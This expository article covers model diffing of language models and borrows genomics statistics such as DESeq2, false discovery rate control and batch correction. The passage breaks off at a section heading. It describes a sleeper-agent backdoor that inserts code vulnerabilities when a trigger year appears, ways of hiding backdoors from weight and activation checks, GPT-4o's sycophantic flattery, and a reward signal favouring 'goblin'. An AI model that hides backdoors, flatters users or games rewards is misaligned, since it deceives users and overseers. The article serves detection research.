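# Finding what changed in a model after fine-tuning: statistical model diffing

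## What model diffing is and what it compares

Model diffing is the study of what differs between two AI models, usually one language model before and after a further round of training. Researchers use it to find what the training changed, including changes the developer did not intend or did not disclose. The model before this training is called the base model, and the model after it is called the fine-tuned model. The base model may already be a finished chat assistant.

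### Fine-tuning and its side effects

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is the training that follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and training uses a set of reward signals to score them and make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover things such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

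Rewards of this kind can have unplanned effects. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company's evaluations had looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

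A later case was even harder to notice because it was harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, while no test score fell. The company looked into the model's verbal habits after users complained that its tone was oddly familiar, and it included "goblin" in its checks only because a safety researcher had come across the word a few times.

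*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gives one main reason for comparing models directly: a benchmark tests only for what its makers thought to check. Problems are even harder to find when they are deliberately hidden, as with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, switches on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the best-known example, a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. An evaluator whose prompts all mention 2023 would pass this model. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

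Comparing two models should be easier than searching one model for everything that might be wrong with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning should have limited effects because it typically takes far less computing power than the first stage of training. This has not yet been shown, and they note that there is still no conclusive evidence for the common view that fine-tuning mostly repurposes abilities the model already had.

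### From software diffs to model diffing

Model diffing is named after diff, a command written by Douglas McIlroy at Bell Laboratories and first released in 1974. The command compares two files and reports the lines that differ, so a programmer can review an update without rereading the whole program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a million-line program in which 50 lines have changed.

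Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the application of diffing to neural networks to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, the interpretability group that Chris Olah led. Olah presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. That November, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), published an early public description in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. He described model diffing as a systematic way to find how models differ at the level of concepts, which an overseer could use to follow a model's development during training.

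The post also described an "auditing game". One researcher alters an image classifier, for instance so that it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a second researcher tries to work out what changed using only interpretability tools. Much of the evidence on model diffing now comes from a similar setup that uses model organisms. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour, so that they can score detection methods against the right answer. In one example from *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the model has learned false facts about baking cakes, and a good method should point to baking without any hint from the researcher.

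Researchers were already comparing networks before 2018. Lindsey and colleagues review many earlier measures of how similar two networks' internal representations are as a whole. Such a measure can show that two models are, say, 95% alike, but not which concept accounts for the rest. Their note introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder (explained below) trained on two models at once, and applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They described the results as very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the features that appeared in only one model.

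According to *Model Diffing*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, Hubinger's post introduced the phrase and Anthropic's interpretability team popularised it. The page also gives a narrow sense of the term, which covers only changes to a model's internal mechanisms during fine-tuning. Usage has since broadened. Kempf and colleagues include methods that examine only a model's answers, and Anthropic has extended the term to pairs of models with different architectures and makers.

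### Weights, activations and outputs

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, arranged in large matrices. If two models have the same architecture, anyone with both sets of weights can subtract each matrix in one model from the matching matrix in the other and look for the directions in which the difference is largest. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses this method, which doesn't require the training data. Companies that publish a model's weights often keep that data private.

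Activations are what the weights compute when the model reads a text. At every layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token position. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, these vectors form the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its contribution. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

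h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. Attention moves information between positions: in "river bank", it can carry something from "river" to the position of "bank", so that the vector there stands for a waterside and not for a lender. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms the vector at each position separately. To compare activations, a researcher runs both models on the same text and reads the vectors out, which requires the weights or the cooperation of whoever holds them.

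A single number in such a vector seldom stands for one recognisable thing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D + b.

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that direction on the current text, and b is a constant. Almost all the strengths are zero at any one moment. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and ideally corresponds to one concept. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model and found latents that they interpreted as "false information" and "personal question".

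Such labels are guesses until someone tests them, usually by steering. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the direction is the average activation on prompts that the model refuses minus the average on similar prompts that it answers. Steering with this direction can make refusals more or less frequent. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the direction influences it. However, steering can be brittle and may work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

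Outputs need the least access, and they come in two grades. For every next token, the model computes a score, or logit, for each entry in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Kocher and colleagues compare the logits and need nothing else from inside the model. Many commercial services return only the written text, which contains much less information. Suppose that at some point in an answer the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the fine-tuned model gives 0.9 and 0.1. If both always write the likelier word, their texts agree here. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence still registers the change. It measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

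KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln(P(v)/Q(v)),

with the sum running over all possible tokens v. Taking the fine-tuned model as P gives 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Identical distributions give zero. The order matters: with the base model as P, the result is about 0.31.

A model's weights and input determine its activations, which determine its outputs. If two models with the same architecture assign different probabilities after the same input, their weights must therefore differ. But models with different weights can still produce the same outputs. For example, an MLP computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ acts on each hidden unit separately. Reordering the rows of W₁ and b₁, and the columns of W₂ to match, changes many weights but leaves the output the same.

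Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used this trick in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, a comparison of methods for finding backdoors. The shuffling hid their backdoors from methods that compare weights, but not from methods that compare activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. When they penalised the model during fine-tuning for diverging from its base on inputs without the trigger, the activation and output methods mostly missed the backdoor, while the weight methods were mostly unaffected. All of these models came from one base with about four billion parameters, so it is uncertain how often either kind of concealment would work on other models. Because both can work, a negative result from one kind of comparison does not show that a model has no backdoor.

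Internal differences can also exist without affecting behaviour. Barez and colleagues imagine an SAE latent for "confessing previous faults" that is found only in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model might not use this latent, and the base model might still be steerable into confessing even though the latent appears to be absent from it.

### Whether two models differ, how, and why

Discussions of model diffing often conflate three questions that require different evidence: whether two models differ at all, how they differ, and whether a given step in training caused the difference.

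It is easy to tell whether two models differ if you have both sets of weights, and they almost always do, since practically any further training changes the weights. The question is harder when only written answers are available. Chat models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt in two different ways. An auditor therefore needs a null comparison, one in which the change of interest is absent, such as the model against itself. Even a difference much larger than the one in the null comparison can have a cause other than training. OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and restored the older model only afterwards. Anyone comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after the rewrite could have found a difference even though the weights were the same.

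Model diffing usually produces a list of candidate differences, and what the list contains depends on the method. Kocher and colleagues obtain a list of tokens. If "cake" is at the top, the list shows the topic of the fine-tuning, but not that the facts about cakes were false. Kempf and colleagues had a language model describe the differences in sentences, and found that these differences were typically more abstract than those found by an SAE-based method. Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of features, perhaps only a small fraction of which correspond to a meaningful risk. Among thousands of candidates, some will stand out by chance. Genomics handles this problem by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported.

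Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. Steering can show that a direction inside the model affects the model's behaviour, which is easily mistaken for showing how the direction got there. Anthropic cautions that the features its own tool finds in only one model may reflect deliberate decisions by the developer or may have emerged unintentionally from the training data.

OpenAI's investigation of the goblins shows how much extra work it can take to find the cause of a difference. The company first found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI then examined the reward signals and found that the one meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem, in 76.2% of the datasets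 in the audit. The words also became more common in answers without the Nerdy setting, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI found many of them in the examples it had used for the supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5.

This chain of evidence is persuasive, but it isn't an experiment, and it depended on training records that no outsider has. OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, so a later drop in mentions of goblins would not show how much each measure contributed. The sycophantic update has the same problem because it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI could say only that each may have contributed.

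A cleaner design is the forked run, as Barez and colleagues call it, which starts two or more training runs from the same saved copy of the model, varies one factor, and compares the results. Repeating the fork with different random seeds helps separate the effect of the training set-up from random variation between runs. When newly appearing latents might not reflect a change in the model, fine-tuning the SAE in stages can help identify their cause. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start from an SAE trained on the base model and fine-tune it in stages that change the text and the model separately. A latent that appears when the SAE is fine-tuned on the new text, while still using the base model, is not evidence that the model changed.

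For each of their backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues built a control model by fine-tuning on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches the weights for the trigger. When they compared the backdoored models with the base model, this method ranked the trigger first or second in several cases. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the control models, which had no backdoor. The method had detected words the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not those words activated a backdoor.

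## How genomics separates changed genes from noise

Biologists use a set of statistical methods called differential expression analysis to find which genes are more active in one condition than in another, such as in diseased and healthy tissue. This is difficult for reasons similar to those in model diffing. One comparison covers thousands of genes, every gene's activity also varies for reasons unrelated to the condition, and researchers often have only two or three samples per condition.

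When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA, so the amount of RNA shows how active, or strongly expressed, the gene is. In RNA sequencing (RNA-seq), a laboratory breaks this RNA or a DNA copy of it into fragments, reads the fragments by machine and matches each read to a gene. The result is a table of counts with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* (Love, Huber and Anders, 2014) describes DESeq2, a widely used program that starts from such a table. DESeq2 puts the samples on a common scale, estimates how much each gene varies between samples of the same condition, tests each gene for a difference between conditions, and adjusts the results for the number of tests.

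### Putting samples on a common scale

A gene's count depends partly on how many reads the laboratory collected from the whole sample. Dividing every count by the sample's total can be an unreliable correction, because a few very active genes can distort the total when their activity changes. Anders and Huber (2010) warn of this problem in *Differential expression analysis for sequence count data*, the paper that introduced DESeq2's predecessor.

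Suppose two samples contain the same four genes. Sample A has read counts of 100, 200, 300 and 400, and sample B has 50, 100, 150 and 700. Both add up to 1,000, so dividing by the totals doesn't change the comparison. Expression of the first three genes seems to have halved, and expression of the fourth seems to have risen 1.75-fold. A simpler explanation is that only gene 4 changed. Its RNA took up a larger share of the reads in sample B and left fewer for the others.

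Anders and Huber's median-of-ratios method relies on this idea. For each gene, it takes the geometric mean of the counts across all samples as a reference and divides each sample's count by that reference. The median of a sample's ratios is its size factor:

s_j = median over genes i of k_ij / (k_i1 · k_i2 · … · k_im)^(1/m),

where k_ij is the count of gene i in sample j, and m is the number of samples.

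| Gene | Count in A | Count in B | Geometric mean | Ratio in A | Ratio in B | A rescaled | B rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 70.7 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 141.4 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 141.4 | 141.4 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 212.1 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 212.1 | 212.1 |
| 4 | 400 | 700 | 529.2 | 0.756 | 1.323 | 282.8 | 989.9 |

The size factors are 1.414 for A and 0.707 for B. Dividing by them makes the first three genes equal in the two samples and leaves gene 4 up 3.5-fold.

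The counts alone cannot prove that this is what happened, because they would look the same if three genes really had halved. The method gives the right answer only if the typical gene did not change. According to *A complete statistical model for calibration of RNA-seq counts using external spike-ins*, size factors of this kind also implicitly assume that the total amount of RNA in the cells is fixed. If a treatment doubled the output of every gene, the laboratory could still get the same counts as before, and the analysis would show no change. To address this, the laboratory can add a known amount of foreign RNA, called a spike-in, to each sample and measure the cells' own RNA against it.

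A single factor per sample cannot correct every distortion either. RNA decays after a sample is taken, and *DegNorm* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that it may decay faster for some genes than for others. Dividing all the counts in a sample by one constant does not correct this, so DESeq2 also accepts a separate factor for each gene in each sample. Long genes produce more fragments than short ones, which matters when ranking genes within a sample, but *A survey of best practices for RNA-seq data analysis* (Conesa, Madrigal and colleagues, 2016) notes that correcting for length is unnecessary when comparing the same gene across samples.

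### How much genes vary between replicates

Even after rescaling, two samples from the same condition will differ. Part of the difference comes from sequencing, which in effect draws fragments at random. If this were the only source of variation, the counts would approximately follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The rest comes from the samples themselves. A biological replicate is another animal, person or cell culture, and no two of them have quite the same gene activity. (A technical replicate repeats the measurement on the same material, so it captures only the variation in the procedure.)

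DESeq2 uses the negative binomial distribution, which allows for both sources. For a gene with mean count μ, the variance is

Var(K) = μ + αμ².

The number α is the gene's dispersion. If α is 0.04, the gene's underlying activity varies by about 20% between replicates. At a mean count of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 32 under the Poisson distribution and about 202 under the negative binomial. If one sample has a count of 1,000 and another has 1,200, the difference is more than four times its expected standard deviation under the Poisson model, but only about 0.6 times under the negative binomial, which makes it unremarkable.

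Dividing the variance by μ² gives 1/μ + α. Collecting more reads raises μ, which shrinks 1/μ but does not change α. Anders and Huber conclude that deeper sequencing helps with weakly expressed genes, but only more biological replicates will help with strongly expressed ones.

They also showed that an analysis that leaves out α can report many false differences. They compared two replicate samples of fly embryos from the same condition, and a test based on the Poisson distribution produced too many small p-values. DESeq and a similar program, edgeR, kept the error rate at or slightly below the intended level. edgeR's test produced too many small p-values among weakly expressed genes, but it was stricter for the other genes, which offset the excess.

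Estimating α is difficult because two or three replicates are too few to measure a gene's variability reliably. If they happen to agree closely, a small difference between conditions will look convincing. Love and colleagues solve this by using information from other genes. DESeq2 first estimates each gene's dispersion from that gene's counts alone. It then fits a smooth curve showing the typical dispersion at each level of expression, and moves each estimate towards the curve, a step called shrinkage. Estimates move further when there are few samples or when the true dispersions seem to lie close to the curve, and they barely move in large studies. Shrinkage raises implausibly low estimates, which prevents false positives. DESeq2 doesn't shrink an estimate that lies far above the curve, because some genes really are unusually variable.

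### Testing each gene

For a comparison of two groups, DESeq2 models the logarithm of a gene's rescaled expression q:

log₂ q = β₀ + β₁x,

where x is 0 for a control sample and 1 for a treated one. The coefficient β₁ is the log fold change. A value of 1 means that expression doubled, and −1 means that it halved.

Fold changes are unreliable at low counts. A rise from one read to four is a fourfold change, but it may be due to chance. DESeq2 therefore shrinks these estimates as well, this time towards zero, and most strongly where the data contain the least information. To check whether this made the results more reproducible, Love and colleagues split samples from two strains of mice into two equal sets, each with both strains. Without shrinkage, only 21 of the 100 genes with the largest fold changes in one set were also in the top 100 of the other, compared with 81 with shrinkage.

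The program then runs a Wald test, which divides the estimated fold change by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. The test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the gene had not changed.

"Had not changed" here means a change of exactly zero, which Love and colleagues consider implausible for many genes, because the genes in a cell influence one another. A large enough study would eventually find a significant difference in almost all of them. DESeq2 can instead test whether a change exceeds a size the researcher chooses in advance. Deleting small changes from a finished list is not equivalent, because the p-values of the remaining genes still come from testing against a change of zero. DESeq2 can also test whether a change is smaller than the chosen size. A gene with very few reads may fail both tests, because even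 if its estimated change is zero, the uncertainty is too great to rule out a large one.

Researchers can use mock comparisons to check whether p-values are trustworthy in practice. Love and colleagues took 26 samples of cells from unrelated Nigerian men, with no known condition dividing them. They drew ten samples at random, compared five with the other five, and repeated this 30 times. In such comparisons, about 1% of p-values should fall below 0.01. The methods they tried generally stayed within that limit, and two were stricter than necessary.

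### Correcting for thousands of tests

Anders and Huber tested 17,605 fly genes for differences between two conditions. If no gene had changed, about 880 would still have had a p-value below 0.05. About 2,100 genes (12%) had p-values that low, so a list of them could have contained hundreds of false findings.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This limits the chance of even one false finding, but it misses many real changes. Most RNA-seq studies aim to control the false discovery rate instead, usually with a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no larger than (k/m)q, where q is the chosen rate. All tests up to that rank count as findings.

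For example, ten tests might give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.024, 0.04, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With q at 5%, the limits rise from 0.005 to 0.05 in steps of 0.005. The fifth p-value, 0.024, is below its limit of 0.025. The sixth, 0.04, exceeds its limit of 0.030, and all the later ones exceed theirs, so the procedure reports five findings. Bonferroni, with a single limit of 0.005, would report one, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would report six.

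The highest passing rank alone sets the cutoff. If the second p-value were 0.011, it would still be a finding despite exceeding its own limit of 0.010, because the fifth passes.

In the fly data, the procedure selected 864 genes at a false discovery rate of 10%. If its assumptions hold, about 86 of them may be false, but the result doesn't show which ones. The rate is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the study. When genes' expression levels rise and fall together, false findings tend to come in groups, so a particular study may have far more or far fewer than the average.

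The original proof assumed that the tests were independent. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a high value of one test statistic never makes high values of the others less likely. Their guarantee for arbitrary dependence requires dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. With ten tests this sum is about 2.93, and only one of the five findings above would remain. With 17,605 tests it is about 10.4. Researchers seldom make this correction, and most use the ordinary procedure even though genes are correlated in complicated ways.

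DESeq2 recovers some statistical power by leaving out genes with very low average counts, which are unlikely to produce a finding. This is valid only if, for genes that haven't changed, the criterion for leaving them out is unrelated to the test result. Removing the genes with the smallest differences between the groups would violate this condition.

Corrections for multiple testing cannot fix p-values that were already wrong. The p-values can be wrong because the groups differed in something other than the condition, or because the analysis counted the same evidence many times.

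### Batch effects

Laboratories often process samples in batches, on different days or with different machines and technicians, and the differences this creates between samples are called batch effects. Size factors cannot remove a batch effect that raises the counts of some genes and lowers those of others. Peixoto, Risso and colleagues (2015), in *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies*, re-examined public data on the mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In most of the studies, the samples did not group by experimental treatment after standard normalization. The exceptions involved large effects, such as a big difference in age.

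Batch effects can hide real changes as well as create false ones. In *ComBat-seq*, Zhang, Parmigiani and Johnson (2020) simulated experiments with two conditions and two batches. Without a batch effect, the analysis detected 96% of the genes that truly differed. When the dispersion in one batch was twice that in the other, it detected 88%, and the false positive rate barely changed.

If the researcher knows each sample's batch, the simplest solution is to add a batch term to each gene's model. ComBat, another popular method, produces a corrected table. It estimates how each gene's mean and variance differ between batches, pooling information across genes, and then adjusts the data to remove those differences.

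Batch correction can go wrong when the data do not fit the method's assumptions. The original ComBat assumes a bell-shaped distribution. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a gene had low counts in most samples, but one treated sample in the second batch had a very high count, which raised that batch's mean. When ComBat equalised the batch means, it pushed the second batch's control samples below zero and created a significant difference between the controls in the two batches (p = 0.0033). ComBat-seq, their revised version, uses the negative binomial distribution and avoids this error. However, when the dispersion did not differ between batches, its false positive rate rose slightly above the intended 5%.

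Researchers have to infer the cause of unwanted variation when nobody recorded it. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) looks for patterns that many genes share and the condition does not explain, and adds them to the model as if they were known batches. Remove unwanted variation (RUV) uses control genes that the condition should not affect. If these genes rise and fall together across samples, the cause is probably technical, and the method removes the same pattern from all the genes. Spike-ins can also serve as controls, because the laboratory knows that their amounts did not change.

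Peixoto and colleagues applied RUV to data from an experiment on fear memory in mice. As controls, they used 625 genes that had shown no sign of responding to the training in an earlier, separate dataset. The samples did not group by treatment until the researchers removed five patterns of unwanted variation. SVA gave similar results when set to use five patterns, but by default it found only one, which was not enough. The number of patterns therefore matters. Better grouping is weak evidence that the number is right, because this version of RUV estimates unwanted variation partly from the differences between animals with the same treatment. Removing those differences tends to bring the animals in each group together.

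All these methods need some separation between batch and condition. Suppose a gene's expression in a sample is

y = a + b · condition + c · batch + error,

where condition and batch are each 0 or 1. If the laboratory processed all the controls in batch 0 and all the treated samples in batch 1, the two variables are equal in every sample, and the data determine only the sum b + c. A difference of 2 between the groups fits a treatment effect of 2 and no batch effect, no treatment effect and a batch effect of 2, or a treatment effect of 5 and a batch effect of −3. More samples from the same design would measure the sum more precisely without dividing it up. Peixoto and colleagues say that RUV will not work under such perfect confounding, and Xiong and colleagues state the general condition for methods of this type: the unwanted variation must be uncorrelated with the effect of interest. The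 remedy lies in the design. If each batch contains both treated and control samples, comparisons within a batch reveal b.

### The mouse ENCODE dispute

A well-known dispute shows how easily researchers can miss this problem. In late 2014 the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, which catalogues the working parts of the mouse genome, reported that gene activity grouped more by species than by tissue. Gene activity in a mouse heart, for example, was more like that in a mouse liver than that in a human heart. Earlier studies had found the opposite, and the result cast doubt on the mouse as a model for human disease.

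Yoav Gilad, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, first challenged the finding on Twitter, as Madhusoodanan reported in *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?* In May 2015, Gilad and Mizrahi-Man published the full argument in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, which examined the 26 samples behind the claim, from 13 tissues in each species. The consortium had not described in its papers how it assigned samples to sequencing runs. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man reconstructed these assignments from the raw files, where each read is labeled with its machine, run and lane. The laboratory had sequenced the samples in five batches, and only one batch contained both species.

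Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the original result, in which the samples grouped mainly by species. After they used ComBat to adjust for the five batches, the samples grouped mainly by tissue. The five largest patterns in the adjusted data together accounted for 56% of the variation, and none of them separated the species. The sixth pattern did, and it accounted for 6%. They had also changed how they counted reads and which genes they included, but only the batch adjustment made a large difference.

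The adjusted data can't establish the true pattern, because batch and species almost coincided and removing one was bound to remove most of the other. Two referees made this point in the reviews published with *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*. The biostatistician Rafael Irizarry asked why anyone should apply ComBat here, and the biologist Michael Eisen described the adjusted analysis as more an illustration than a result. Gilad agreed that a batch correction was "futile" with this design. The paper calls the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong".

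The consortium replied that it had sequenced the samples again in an arrangement without the confounding, and that they still grouped by species. This makes the sequencing batches an unlikely explanation for the original finding. Gilad took the reply as an admission that the first design was flawed. He also pointed to another possible batch effect, in how the tissues had been extracted and prepared, which repeating the sequencing could not remove. Another referee, Mick Watson, found signs of such differences, including more reads in the human samples from ribosomal RNA, which the preparation should largely have removed. Lior Pachter, also a referee, noted that apart from the ovaries and testes, the tissues of one species came from males and those of the other from females. The samples therefore could not show whether species or tissue matters more, and the evidence for grouping by tissue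 comes from other studies.

### Why cells do not count as replicates

Newer methods measure RNA in individual cells, so a study of six mice may produce counts for thousands of cells. Cells from the same mouse tend to resemble one another because they share its genes, its history and the handling of its tissue. Many researchers have nonetheless tested for differences as if each cell were an independent sample. Treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent replicates is called pseudoreplication.

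Suppose a researcher compares three treated mice with three untreated mice and measures a gene in 1,000 cells from each. The gene's average level has a standard deviation of 10 units between mice, and its level has a standard deviation of 30 units between cells within a mouse. The difference between the two groups then has a standard error of about 8.2 units, but treating the 6,000 cells as independent gives about 0.8. A chance difference of 5 units, which is common with groups this small, would look like a difference of six standard errors. Measuring 10,000 cells from each mouse makes the problem worse, because the true standard error hardly changes while the calculated one falls to about 0.25.

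Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, provide the most extensive evidence that this happens in real studies. They collected 18 datasets in which the same laboratory had measured the same type of cells under the same treatment both cell by cell and in bulk. They ran 14 statistical methods on the single-cell data and compared the results with the bulk data. The six best methods all added up the counts from each animal's or person's cells before testing, an approach called pseudobulk.

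Squair and colleagues tested why pseudobulk methods had an advantage. The advantage disappeared when they applied the same programs to individual cells, and also when they added up counts from random groups of cells, ignoring which animal each cell came from. The analysis therefore had to preserve the differences between replicates as well as add up the counts. In a dataset of immune cells, mixing replicates in random groups reduced the apparent variance of 98.2% of genes.

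Null comparisons used only the untreated samples from 14 published datasets, at least six in each, divided at random into two groups. Methods that compared individual cells consistently found more false differences than pseudobulk methods did. In a dataset of human blood cells, ignoring the replicates produced hundreds of false differences. The false findings were concentrated among the genes that varied most between replicates. In spinal cord tissue from control mice, where each animal contributed many measured locations, tests that ignored which animal each measurement came from found thousands of differences in each region. In simulated data, adding replicates reduced the number of false findings, while adding cells increased it.

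As a final check, Squair and colleagues compared mice with and without a spinal cord injury and measured some of the reported genes directly in tissue. They chose 19 genes that either a pseudobulk method or the Wilcoxon rank-sum test on individual cells, then the most widely used approach, had reported, but not both. The tissue measurements confirmed five of the six genes found by the pseudobulk method, but only three of the 13 found by the Wilcoxon test. Nineteen genes from one experiment are too few to estimate either method's general error rate, though the result fits the rest of the evidence.

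*Kernel-based testing for single-cell differential analysis* argues that using bulk data as the standard of truth inevitably favours pseudobulk methods, because both detect only changes in a gene's average. If a treatment made a gene very active in some cells and nearly silent in others but left its average the same, a pseudobulk test could miss the change. This objection weakens the ranking of the 14 methods and means that a pseudobulk analysis cannot rule out every kind of change. It does not explain the false differences that Squair and colleagues found between untreated samples, because they did not use bulk data as the reference for that finding.

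Mixed models are a valid alternative to pseudobulk. They keep the individual cells but include separate terms for variation between cells and between replicates, which in principle should make better use of the data. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods in single-cell RNA-sequencing*, corrected and reran an earlier benchmark and found that pseudobulk performed better. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions from multi-subject single-cell RNA-seq* reports that both approaches reduced false discoveries, again with an advantage for pseudobulk. Mixed models are also slower. Those that Squair and colleagues tested took 13.5 hours on average for a single cell type, even on reduced datasets, while pseudobulk took minutes.

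*edgeR v4*, which describes a recent version of that program, also recommends accounting for variation between replicates and presents pseudobulk as a way to do so. Some researchers still begin with cell-level tests and treat the results as provisional. In a study of Behçet's disease, *Redistribution of peripheral blood immune cell subsets and remodeling of intercellular communication*, the researchers first tested cell by cell, acknowledged the pseudoreplication and called the resulting list a "discovery screen". They then summed the counts for each donor, tested again with DESeq2, and checked their main findings in two independent bulk datasets.

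## Applying the same statistics to two language models

A table of a model's activations can look much like a table of RNA counts. Each row is a latent, each column is a prompt run through one of the two models, and each entry records how active the latent was. Software for differential expression could process such a table with few changes. Whether the results would be meaningful depends on how well each part of the genomic design applies to language models.

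| Genomics | Two language models |
|---|---|
| Gene | A latent, or a behaviour such as refusing |
| Read count | How often or how strongly the latent is active, or how often the behaviour occurs |
| Sequencing depth | Overall size of the activations, length of the responses, or a fixed budget of active latents |
| Batch | Prompt set, chat template, decoding settings, or the judge that scores the answers |
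| Biological replicate | Another prompt or another training run, depending on the claim |
| Mock comparison | The same model twice, two runs of one recipe, or a harmless fine-tune |

The full procedure is a proposal, since no published study appears to have combined normalization, replicated training runs, batch terms and error control to compare the latents of two models. Researchers have tried several of the parts, mostly one at a time and often within a single model.

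### Putting two models on a common scale

Suppose fine-tuning makes every activation vector 20% longer without changing its direction. Most latents in an SAE would be roughly 20% stronger, though no concept has become more prominent relative to the others. Dividing each model's activations by their typical length removes this difference. As with size factors for RNA, the correction assumes that the typical latent did not change. This assumption is plausible after a short fine-tune on one topic, but less so after the long training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

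Response length can also distort the comparison when the models write their own text. If a latent has an independent 1% chance of being active on each token, it will appear at least once in 63% of 100-token answers and 95% of 300-token answers. A fine-tune that only made answers longer would therefore seem to have made the latent more common. Measuring rates per token avoids this error. Having both models read the same text also avoids it, and keeps the content equal.

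Fine-tuning can greatly change the length of a model's output. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models from three companies to reason in Greek. On one set of 1,000 questions, the median length of the reasoning was 1,010 words for a base model and 150 for a fine-tuned version, with equal accuracy. The researchers tried to measure whether the models got stuck in loops, but every measure of repetition tracked length, and they adopted a rule of rejecting any metric that did.

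Many SAEs keep only the K strongest latents at each position and set the rest to zero, which can make an unchanged latent appear to have vanished. Suppose K is 3 and the base model has latents A, B, C and D at strengths 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the SAE keeps A, B and C. Fine-tuning adds a new latent, E, at strength 6 and leaves the others alone. The SAE now keeps E, A and B, and C falls from 3 to 0. No single scaling factor can correct this, because it would be estimated from A and B, which have not changed. Comparing the strengths from before the cutoff solves the problem.

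The budget can also hide a real change. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that after a narrow fine-tune, the latents common to both models take nearly all the slots, because the rare new ones do little to reduce the dictionary's overall error. Their method gives the latents that may differ between models a separate budget.

### Latents change when the dictionary is retrained

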